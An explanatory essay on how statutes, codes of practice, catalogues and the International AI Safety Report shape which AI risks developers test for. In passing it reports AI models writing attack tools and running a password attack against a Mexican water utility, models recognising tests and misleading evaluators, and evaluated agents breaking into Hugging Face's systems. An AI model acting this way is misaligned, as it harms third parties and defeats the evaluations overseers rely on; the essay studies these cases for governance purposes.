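# How Laws, Codes and Public Institutions Decide Which AI Risks Get Tested

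## What a risk list is and how it comes to direct testing

Developers of advanced AI models, and some governments, test those models for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or produce a biological weapon. A risk list is a text that names the dangers to test for. Each entry is a risk domain, an area of possible harm for which someone can assess a model. Such lists now appear in statutes, codes of practice, the mandates of government testing institutes and the published policies of AI companies. They overlap heavily, but they differ somewhat in which dangers they name and more in whom they bind.

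Assessing a model for even one risk domain takes a lot of work, so testing is selective and it matters which risks are on the list. Jurisdictions and companies differ in who sets the list and in what happens to risks left off it.

### What an assessment involves

Assessing a model for a risk domain means gathering evidence on whether the model makes a certain kind of harm more likely or more severe. The main tool is the model evaluation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after deployment. The term covers several methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks. In red-teaming, people or automated systems search for ways to make the model misbehave. An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with and without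 the model.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, made an early distinction between two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, while alignment evaluations measure whether it is inclined to use those abilities for harm. Neither measures risk directly. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) treat capabilities as sources of risk and use "risk" only for what emerges when a capability combines with a threat actor and a vulnerable target. For example, working attack code written by a model causes harm only when someone uses it against a poorly defended system.

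A test result also needs a threshold, a limit set in advance that triggers some action when a model crosses it. Older safety-critical industries state such limits as probabilities of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this figure with practice in AI. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes, capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk, though they are an imperfect proxy for it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets such a threshold at the point where a model would make someone much better able to do severe harm than the tools already available to them. *What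 Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on the threshold while they design the test, because a threshold still open to debate once the scores are in gives little protection against a developer that is eager to release.

Most of the lists apply only to frontier models, and that term has no single definition. Bengio and colleagues use it for particularly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, and it sets no threshold for model size or training compute because the boundary moves with the technology. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter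 in the EU's General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025) ("the Code") assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's threshold, if left unchanged, could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

### Why nobody tests for everything

Each risk domain needs a scenario of how the harm would happen, a test that fits the scenario, people who understand both the field and the model, and a threshold. None of these carries over easily to another domain; a virologist, for example, cannot grade an attack on an industrial control system.

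The final version of the Code, dated 10 July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and states that evaluators should have qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks drawn from the literature, now holds over 1,700 entries, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). One team that spent 20 business days on each entry would need about 136 years. This estimate is crude, since many entries overlap and many would never need a full evaluation, but nobody could hire enough evaluators to cover the whole list.

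Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 22 specialists, describe people who have both deep domain knowledge and enough understanding of AI development as even scarcer than domain experts in general. Ziosi and colleagues find that more realistic evaluations are often slow and costly, particularly when they need many qualified participants, and that tests in areas close to national security can themselves pose security risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises starting with a limited and defined number of risk scenarios.

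Following that advice will underestimate the total risk if the chosen scenarios cover only part of the danger. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds. They also find no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, so someone has to decide, usually by drawing up a risk list.

### Four kinds of list, by force

Risk catalogues, such as the MIT repository and NIST AI 600-1, the US standards agency's profile of generative AI risks, describe risks but don't require anyone to act on them. They help people overlook fewer risks and give people from different fields a common vocabulary. Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on risk assessment, warn that a long catalogue can seem complete when it isn't.

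Scientific reports also weigh the evidence for each risk they name. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, is the leading example. Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so a chapter on cyberattacks may persuade a government to fund tests but does not require any.

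Mandates direct the work of a public body. A testing institute whose mandate includes cyberattack will spend staff time on it, but the mandate does not bind developers. The UK AI Security Institute is in this position. The chairs of the Code remark that it "does not even have regulation to enforce."

Obligations fall on the developer and come from legal texts or the company's own policy. These sources differ in force. The AI Act is binding law. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with that law, but it makes four risks compulsory for its signatories. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", but under the Code's own text, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company policy is weaker still because the company can rewrite it, although California and New York have passed laws requiring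 large developers to publish such policies. A policy may still direct testing quite closely within the company. For example, Version 2 of OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to maintain a threat model (an account of how severe harm could arise) and matching capability thresholds for every "Tracked Category".

An entry can also move from a weaker list to a stronger one. When signatories of the Code compile their own list of possible systemic risks, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, and from initiatives the Office endorses for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A developer may therefore have to consider a finding from an institute that has no power over developers.

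### One attack, several classifications

Lists differ in what they sort by as well as in how binding they are, and a real case shows why the sorting affects testing. In January 2026 an unknown intruder broke into the office network of a municipal water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos, an industrial security firm, examined over 350 files from the intrusion. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, describes an attacker who relied on two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control systems. Claude wrote most of the attack tools. While mapping the network, it also found a server that linked the office systems to the utility's industrial equipment, flagged it as a valuable target and ran an automated password-guessing attack against it. The attack failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder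 reached the control systems.

A list that sorts risks by harm would put the Monterrey attack under public health or critical infrastructure. The Code sorts this way, using five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The same category would also include accidents, such as a model that helps run a water treatment plant and gets a chlorine dose wrong. A test based on this category would simulate the plant and check what happens to the water.

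If a list sorts risks by capability instead, as most company policies do, the same attack falls under offensive cyber capability, along with bank theft and ransomware. The tester then measures whether the model can find software flaws and write code that exploits them, and the test need not involve water.

A risk list organized by actor leads to a different experiment. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* sorts risks by who would misuse a model, and some risk modellers combine actor, target and method of attack in one scheme. A model may add little to what a state agency's own specialists can do but help a newcomer a great deal. Testers can find out how much it helps newcomers by running an uplift study with them.

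Cause is the remaining principle. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Monterrey was malicious use. Had an AI agent attacked the utility against the wishes of its operator, the event would count as a malfunction, under loss of control, and the relevant test would concern the model's inclinations more than its hacking skill. (Their "systemic risks" are effects on labour markets and human autonomy. In the AI Act the same phrase means large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, so the two lists share a word without sharing a category.)

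These differences could have changed the verdict on the Monterrey incident. Dragos concluded that the models supplied no new industrial attack techniques, but gave the intruder speed and a missing understanding of the target. A capability test limited to novel techniques would probably have missed the danger. An uplift study with people untrained in industrial systems would have had a better chance of catching it. The reporting deadline also depends on how an incident is classified. Leaving aside whether EU rules cover an incident in Mexico, the Code gives a signatory five days to report its model's role in a serious cybersecurity breach, but two days if the result is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

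Few risk lists stick to one principle. The Code's two-sentence entry on cyber offence names a capability, a target (critical infrastructure) and lower barriers for malicious actors. A developer can satisfy such an entry with quite different tests.

### From list to test

The steps from a listed domain to a finished assessment are much the same everywhere, though their names vary. The Code describes them most fully. The right-hand column below shows them applied to a hypothetical test for a Monterrey-type attack.

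| Step | What a signatory of the Code does | Water-system example |
|---|---|---|
| Listed domain | Takes up the four specified risks and searches for others (Measure 2.1) | Cyber offence, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Scenario | Describes how the risk might materialise (Measure 2.2) | A person without industrial training moves from a utility's office network to its pump controls |
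| Evaluation | Runs state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones (Measure 3.2) | Novices attempt the route in a replica network, some with the model and some without |
| Threshold | Defines measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached (Measure 4.1) | Novices with the model reach the controls in more than an agreed share of attempts |
| Safeguard | Adds mitigations that withstand attempts to evade them (Measure 5.1) | Filters and account monitoring stop requests to probe industrial gateways |
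| Report | Sends a Model Report to the AI Office before placing the model on the market (Commitment 7) | The developer explains the result and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable |

The sequence can loop. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again before going ahead.

The list determines only the first row. Under the Code, the developer writes the scenarios, in whatever number and detail are "appropriate", chooses the tests and defines the tiers. CSET notes that providers also decide how much risk is acceptable, although they must do so in advance. Two companies can therefore test for noticeably different things under the same entry. One may set its threshold at a novice who reaches the pump controls, and the other at a model that discovers a new flaw in the control software.

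A risk outside the four specified ones can still enter the sequence if the developer's own search identifies it as systemic. The Code requires measurable tiers for the four, but it lets the developer use different acceptance criteria for any other systemic risk that tiers do not suit. OpenAI's policy has a comparable second rank called "Research Categories". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the company's commitment to develop threat models further and advance the science of measurement for these categories. A risk that is neither on the list nor found by the developer's search gets no scenario, and therefore no test designed to find it.

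## Broad catalogues of AI harms: NIST AI 600-1 and the MIT AI Risk Repository

A developer that has to search for risks beyond a short mandatory list can start with broad catalogues of AI harms, two of which are especially well known. NIST AI 600-1, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists twelve risks and suggests ways to manage them. The MIT AI Risk Repository compiles the risks named in 74 other documents, including NIST AI 600-1.

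### Twelve risks from a standards agency

NIST wrote its catalogue because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for a generative AI companion to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST had released that framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. It divides the handling of AI risk into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, Map covers the setting and possible impacts, Measure covers the testing and tracking of risks, and Manage covers the response to them. A "profile" adapts these functions to one technology or setting. The profile for generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), shares its main title with the original framework, so the easiest way to tell them apart is by the profile's number, NIST AI 600-1.

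NIST released a draft for comment in April 2024 and the final text on 26 July. The agency included only risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and for which some evidence already existed. It left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design abilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
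| Confabulation | False content that a model states with confidence, commonly called hallucination |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm or crime, and hateful material |
| Data Privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data, and correct guesses about sensitive facts |
| Environmental Impacts | Effects of the heavy computing that training and running models require |
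| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and overly uniform outputs |
| Human-AI Configuration | Over-reliance on AI, unwarranted aversion to it, and emotional entanglement |
| Information Integrity | Misinformation and deliberate disinformation on a large scale, including deepfakes |
| Information Security | Help with hacking, malware and phishing, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
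| Intellectual Property | Unauthorised copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Third-party data, models or software that nobody can trace or has properly vetted |

Because of the evidence rule, loss of control, which every signatory of the Code must assess, is not among the twelve risks. But NIST applied the rule unevenly. It kept CBRN on the list while reporting that the language models of the time gave little more help than a search engine with planning a biological attack.

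The rest of the profile consists mainly of over 200 suggested actions, each with a code for its place in the parent framework. GV-1.3-003, for example, is the third action under Govern 1.3, which deals with how much risk management an organisation needs given the risk it will tolerate. The action is to set up a test plan, before developing highly capable models, for periodic checks on the misuse of CBRN information and offensive cyber capabilities. NIST tags it with two of the twelve risks, CBRN and Information Security. An action under Govern 1.2, on internal and external evaluation of "risk-relevant capabilities", has the same two tags. Both actions therefore involve testing capabilities in domains that are already on the short lists.

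The actions also cover the twelve risks unevenly because of how NIST gathered advice. Its public working group dealt with only four subjects: governance, content provenance (tracing where content came from), testing before deployment and incident disclosure. NIST said that later revisions would add risks and actions as evidence emerged.

### The profile's status in 2026

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction to write the profile. The revocation did not withdraw the profile, which was never binding. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called on NIST to revise the parent framework by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

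The plan names the framework but not the profile. If NIST made matching changes to the profile, they would affect at least three of the twelve entries: Information Integrity, Harmful Bias or Homogenization, and Environmental Impacts. In the last of these, NIST compares the carbon emissions from training one language model to those of 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York. The entries on weapons and hacking would not change.

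The revision does not seem to have appeared by November 2026, although the evidence is indirect. Saxton (2026) still uses the 2023 version in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, a private cross-reference between the framework and a set of AI controls, and gives 10 November 2026 as the date of the last check. NIST has meanwhile updated related work, releasing a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems on 9 November, with a focus on AI agents, and inviting comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft uses "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI, throughout. It overlaps with only half of one entry in the profile, the part of Information Security that concerns attacks on AI systems.

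### How the MIT team built its repository

Existing lists of AI risks often use one word for different dangers, or different words for the same danger. A "privacy" risk, for instance, can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government surveils people. To address this problem, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to collect the existing lists and sort their contents into a common scheme in MIT's *The AI Risk Repository*, which they updated in March 2026.

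In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. These searches, along with citation searches and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that re-ranked the remaining records after each decision to put likely matches first. They stopped when further screening seemed unlikely to find many more relevant documents. The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations added another 31.

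To qualify, a document had to propose its own broad classification of AI risks. The team excluded work on a single sector or type of risk, such as a detailed study of risks in medical AI, and anything not in English. A Chinese list could qualify only if it had an English version.

Five of the authors then copied each risk category and subcategory into a database, keeping the original wording as far as possible. The current version has 1,725 entries, but some overlap, so this is not the number of distinct dangers. For example, "privacy risks" and the leaking of sensitive information can be separate entries, even though the first includes the second. The number of entries also depends on how finely each source divides its subject. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), nine new documents added about 600 risk categories in April 2025, while nine others added about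 200 in December.

The last step was to code the entries by two taxonomies. For each one the team took a published scheme, tried it on a sample of risks, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated the process until the scheme was stable. The Causal Taxonomy grew out of Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of pathways to dangerous AI. It consists of three questions:

- **Entity:** does the risk come from a decision or action by a human or by an AI system?
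- **Intent:** is the harm an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "Other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The coders recorded the cause that each source presented rather than their own judgement, and could code 1,480 of the entries this way. The sources attributed 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. They presented 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. They placed 62% of risks after deployment and 13% before it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that this emphasis on deployed systems may draw attention away from dangers that arise during development.

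The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by hazard and harm. The team started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues and added categories such as AI system safety. The Domain Taxonomy now has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and the team used it to code 1,506 entries.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
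| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities of AI systems and attacks on them |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
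| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency or interpretability; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

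AI system safety and socioeconomic and environmental harm are the most common domains, each appearing in over three quarters of the documents. The rarest subdomains also belong to the safety domain. Only two documents (3%) discuss the welfare and rights of AI systems, and 7% discuss multi-agent risks, such as collusion between AI systems or failures that spread from one to another. These figures measure how often documents mention a risk, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The coding is also somewhat uncertain, because one person coded each risk before discussing it with colleagues, and the team has not formally tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way.

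### Coding a fraud with cloned voices

Suppose a criminal group uses a commercial product to clone voices from social media clips. Its software then phones thousands of people, posing as relatives who urgently need money.

In MIT's causal coding, the entity is human, the intent is intentional and the timing is post-deployment. This combination is the most common in the database and accounts for 18% of its risks.

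The domain is harder to choose, because a coder has to pick the single most relevant subdomain and two could apply. The fraud subdomain includes impersonating a trusted person for illegitimate financial benefit, which fits well. But Slattery and colleagues also mention phishing with the cloned voice of a loved one under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Fraud is the better choice because the callers want money, although a coder who gave more weight to the thousands of calls could defend the other. The fraud subdomain is numbered 4.3 in the paper but 4.2 on the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, where 4.3 refers to cyberattacks and weapons.

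NIST AI 600-1 has no entry for fraud, and the same scheme falls under at least three of its twelve risks. Information Integrity includes fraudulent content that impersonates others, Information Security includes phishing, and Intellectual Property mentions disputes over the use of a person's voice without permission. NIST also has no codes for the causal questions. It describes how risks vary by source and by stage of the AI lifecycle, but does not classify each risk by either.

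The two catalogues thus differ on what makes the scheme a distinct risk, and testers who followed them would design different experiments. The MIT category centres on personal gain, so a tester would naturally measure how many people would hand over money. NIST's suggested actions under Information Integrity include measuring how well provenance methods such as watermarking work, so a tester might check whether a cloned voice still carries a detectable mark after a phone call. Under Information Security, the tester would measure how much the product helps someone run a phishing campaign. Under Intellectual Property, the issue is consent, which an identity check at sign-up may establish better than any test of the model.

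### Why breadth seldom leads to a test

Neither catalogue sets a test result that would stop the release of the voice-cloning product. NIST advises organisations to set their own minimum thresholds and use them in "go/no-go" decisions on deployment. The MIT repository contains no thresholds. If five listeners in a hundred believed the cloned voice, a company could cite either catalogue and still release the product.

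A long list of risks also has to be put in order of priority. NIST again leaves this to users, suggesting that they maintain a hierarchy of identified and expected risks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not record how likely or severe each risk is.

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland have since filled part of this gap by asking 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains by likelihood and severity for 2025 to 2030. MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* reported in July 2026 that the five with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false or misleading information.

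This ranking is of limited use for testing because competitive dynamics and power centralisation are conditions of markets and institutions. An evaluator cannot measure them by giving a model tasks. The same is true of most of the socioeconomic domain, which accounts for a quarter of the subdomains. Governance failure may be a grave risk, but it needs a different kind of study.

Records of past harm are another basis for ranking risks. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a tracker in which a language model rates real incidents on 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The model's ratings match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. But the incidents come from voluntary reports, and the scale cannot capture harm that builds up across many events, such as lost jobs. The tracker also provides little evidence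 about catastrophes that have not yet happened, the kind of risk that most frontier testing concerns.

The largest obstacle is that nobody has to act on either catalogue. NIST notes that not every suggested action applies to every organisation, and its own testing institute, CAISI, concentrates on a few national security risks rather than all twelve. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's companion database, *AI Risk Mitigations*, lists over 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks and records who should carry out each one, but developers face no penalty for ignoring the measures assigned to them.

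### What a long list can still do

Defenders of catalogues can reply that catalogues are meant to show what shorter lists leave out, not to set the order of tests. There is good evidence that they are useful for this. The average document in the MIT repository covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the fullest covers 20. When the repository first appeared, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks in the collection. Slattery and colleagues recommend using the subdomains as a checklist for design reviews.

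The Code's four specified risks can be checked this way. In the MIT scheme, cyber offence and CBRN both belong to the subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons. Loss of control corresponds mainly to AI that pursues its own goals, and harmful manipulation mainly to disinformation and influence at scale. On this rough matching, the four risks fall mainly in three subdomains, with some overlap with a fourth, dangerous capabilities. The list does not cover ordinary fraud, multi-agent failures or emotional dependence on chatbots, so these are left out unless a developer identifies them in its own search. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since the Code concerns large-scale risks from the most advanced models. The comparison at least lets readers ask the reason for each omission.

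Researchers have begun to run this check on a much larger scale. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the MIT team and CSET had mapped over 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including the risk taxonomy. Such a map can show which risks lawmakers write about, but finding out whether anyone tests for them requires evidence about the tests themselves.

Catalogues also have blind spots. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that what people present as objective risk results from human choices about what to name, measure and address. They also argue that treating risk as a technical problem favours technical fixes over questions of rights, accountability and remedy. The MIT repository includes many social harms, so the criticism about technical fixes applies to it less than to the short lists. The criticism about human choices still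 applies fully, because the repository can reveal a gap only if at least one of its 74 sources has already named the missing risk.

Some organisations use the MIT repository. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists a set of harmonised controls and open-source risk tools among the projects that draw on it. Slattery and colleagues also suggest that it could support compliance with the EU's AI Act. The repository has no legal status under the Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, two months before the repository's first release.

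NIST's profile has firmer standing because a state law cites it by title. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the most recent version of the profile or with another recognised risk management framework.

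The defence gives companies a reason to adopt the profile but does not require any particular test, since the profile's users choose their own actions and thresholds. Because the act refers to the most recent version of the profile, a federal revision of the twelve risks would also change what counts as compliance in Texas.

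## The International AI Safety Report and its influence on test programmes

The *International AI Safety Report* ("the Safety Report") covers far fewer risks than the NIST and MIT catalogues, and it assesses the scientific evidence for each one. The catalogues leave readers to judge which risks deserve a test. There is little proof that the Safety Report shaped any official test list, even though governments asked for it and regulators, testing institutes and AI companies all help produce it.

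### How governments and reviewers take part

The countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, agreed in November 2023 to support a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. The resulting International AI Safety Report is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) names the UN climate panel's reports as the inspiration. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

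The UK government commissioned the Safety Report. Its technology ministry, DSIT (2025), committed to providing the secretariat until there is a suitable long-term international home. The secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, so the body that supports the writers also tests models. DSIT's contract notice, *International Resource* (2025), records a direct award of £720,000 to Mila to recruit the experts and deliver the text of the second edition.

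A team of over 30 people writes each draft. Outside specialists comment on early versions, and a consolidated draft then goes to senior academic advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The companies that reviewed the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so they were commenting on the dangers of their own products. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to accept.

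Some panel members are officials. In 2025 the EU's nominee came from the AI Office and the American nominee from the Department of Commerce, the parent department of NIST and CAISI. Of the 30 countries, only the United States dropped out for the second edition. It commented on drafts but declined to back the final text. That left 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, according to Bengio and colleagues.

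Neither edition recommends policies. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that policymakers themselves have to balance the opportunities against the risks and choose how cautious to be where the evidence is ambiguous. It calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may turn out to be useless, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. Not recommending policies probably also helps to keep China, the EU and the UK on one panel.

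### From thirteen risks to eight

The International AI Safety Report has grouped risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks since its interim version, but the risks within these categories have changed.

| Category | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
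| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Bias | No section |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global AI R&D divide | No section |
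| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks of copyright infringement | No section |
| Systemic risks | No section | Risks to human autonomy |

Some risk categories had already changed names once. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed reliability issues as "product functionality issues", and it had a section on "dual use science risks" where the later report has one on biological and chemical attacks.

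The one new entry in 2026 is human autonomy, which concerns people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. They also note that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness.

In his foreword, Bengio explains the six removals. He writes that, after consultation, the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high. The narrower scope was also meant to complement other work, in particular that of a new UN scientific panel. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the team left out, but does not mention the R&D divide or market concentration.

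This is nearly the opposite of NIST's rule, which excluded speculative risks. The Safety Report's team also applied its own rule loosely. It dropped privacy but kept fraud with cloned voices, which is hardly an uncertain future danger. The report itself says there is now robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media.

The team published two shorter updates between the two editions because, as Bengio wrote, the field moves too quickly for a single yearly publication. The January 2025 edition had already needed a late note from the chair because OpenAI released test results for a much stronger model, o3, after the writing closed on 5 December 2024. The first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in October and revisited biological risks, cyberattacks, manipulation, jobs and human oversight of AI. The second, *Second Key Update* (Bengio,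 Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in November and covered safeguards and risk management.

The October update's most important finding for testers was that, in a few laboratory studies, models recognised they were being evaluated and produced outputs that misled evaluators about their abilities or training objectives. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report stated that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This behaviour weakens tests in every risk domain.

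The 2026 edition is also partly out of date. It stated that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, but that summer AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies three conditions that combined in the incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

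Whether this refutes the Safety Report depends on the definition of "loss of control". The Safety Report reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and people did stop the OpenAI agents. The UN panel uses it when humans cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop a system. A tester who followed the UN definition would look for unreliable control, which can appear long before control is lost for good.

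### Two meanings of "systemic"

In the Safety Report, a risk is systemic if it results from widespread deployment across society and the economy. One company's chatbot cannot disrupt a labour market by itself, but millions of people and firms using such tools might. The AI Act uses the term only for large-scale risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Cyber offence can therefore be a systemic risk under EU rules, and loss of control is one under the Code, whereas the Safety Report classes the first as malicious use and the second as a malfunction.

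The International AI Safety Report and the EU AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", but a risk the report lists as systemic may not qualify under the Act. The report's January 2025 edition listed privacy as a systemic risk, partly because models can leak personal details, such as someone's phone number, from their training data. Much weaker models can do the same, so under a strict reading of the Act this risk is not specific to the most advanced models, however many people it affects. The risk from a model that could identify anonymous writers far better than any earlier system would be more likely to qualify.

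The drafters of the EU Code took roughly this strict view in their third draft, of March 2025. They put privacy on a list of optional risks and left out the environment. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Safety Report "explicitly recognises as systemic risks privacy and environmental risks", and treats the draft as a departure from a growing international consensus.

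CDT described both texts correctly, but the Safety Report's category does not show whether a risk meets the Act's definition. If anything, the category counts against CDT, because the January 2025 edition introduces systemic risks as going "beyond the risks directly posed by capabilities of individual models", and the drafters required a direct link to capabilities.

Other parts of CDT's argument do not depend on the word. The Act's recitals mention harm to privacy, its Article 56 requires the Code to take international approaches into account, and CDT's objection to the drafters' strict reading was part of a wider case about fundamental rights. A joint letter from civil society groups, which CDT (2025) published the same month, cited a better passage from the Safety Report, which counts bias and privacy violations among harms that are "already well established". That passage supports the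 argument only in part, because the same edition notes that researchers had found no evidence of *widespread* privacy violations from general-purpose AI.

The 2026 edition states in a footnote that the AI Act uses "systemic" differently. That edition no longer had sections on privacy or the environment, so CDT could not have made the same comparison with it.

### Citation, influence and resemblance

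A citation of the Safety Report shows that the drafters of a rule or agenda knew of it, but not that it changed their choices. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a research agenda from May 2025, gives the clearest acknowledgement, stating that it builds on the Safety Report. Bengio was one of the writers of the Consensus. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also cites the Safety Report, in its second edition, alongside the UN panel's preliminary report. Like the Singapore Consensus, it does not require anyone to run a test.

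The evidence that the Safety Report influenced the EU Code is weaker. In their introduction to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters say they continued to draw on "international approaches", a phrase that could cover the Safety Report and much else. CDT and its allies cited the report when they sought changes to the draft, but the final Code still left privacy and the environment out of its four specified risks. The report's future findings would reach developers more directly if the AI Office endorsed it as a source that the Code's signatories must consider.

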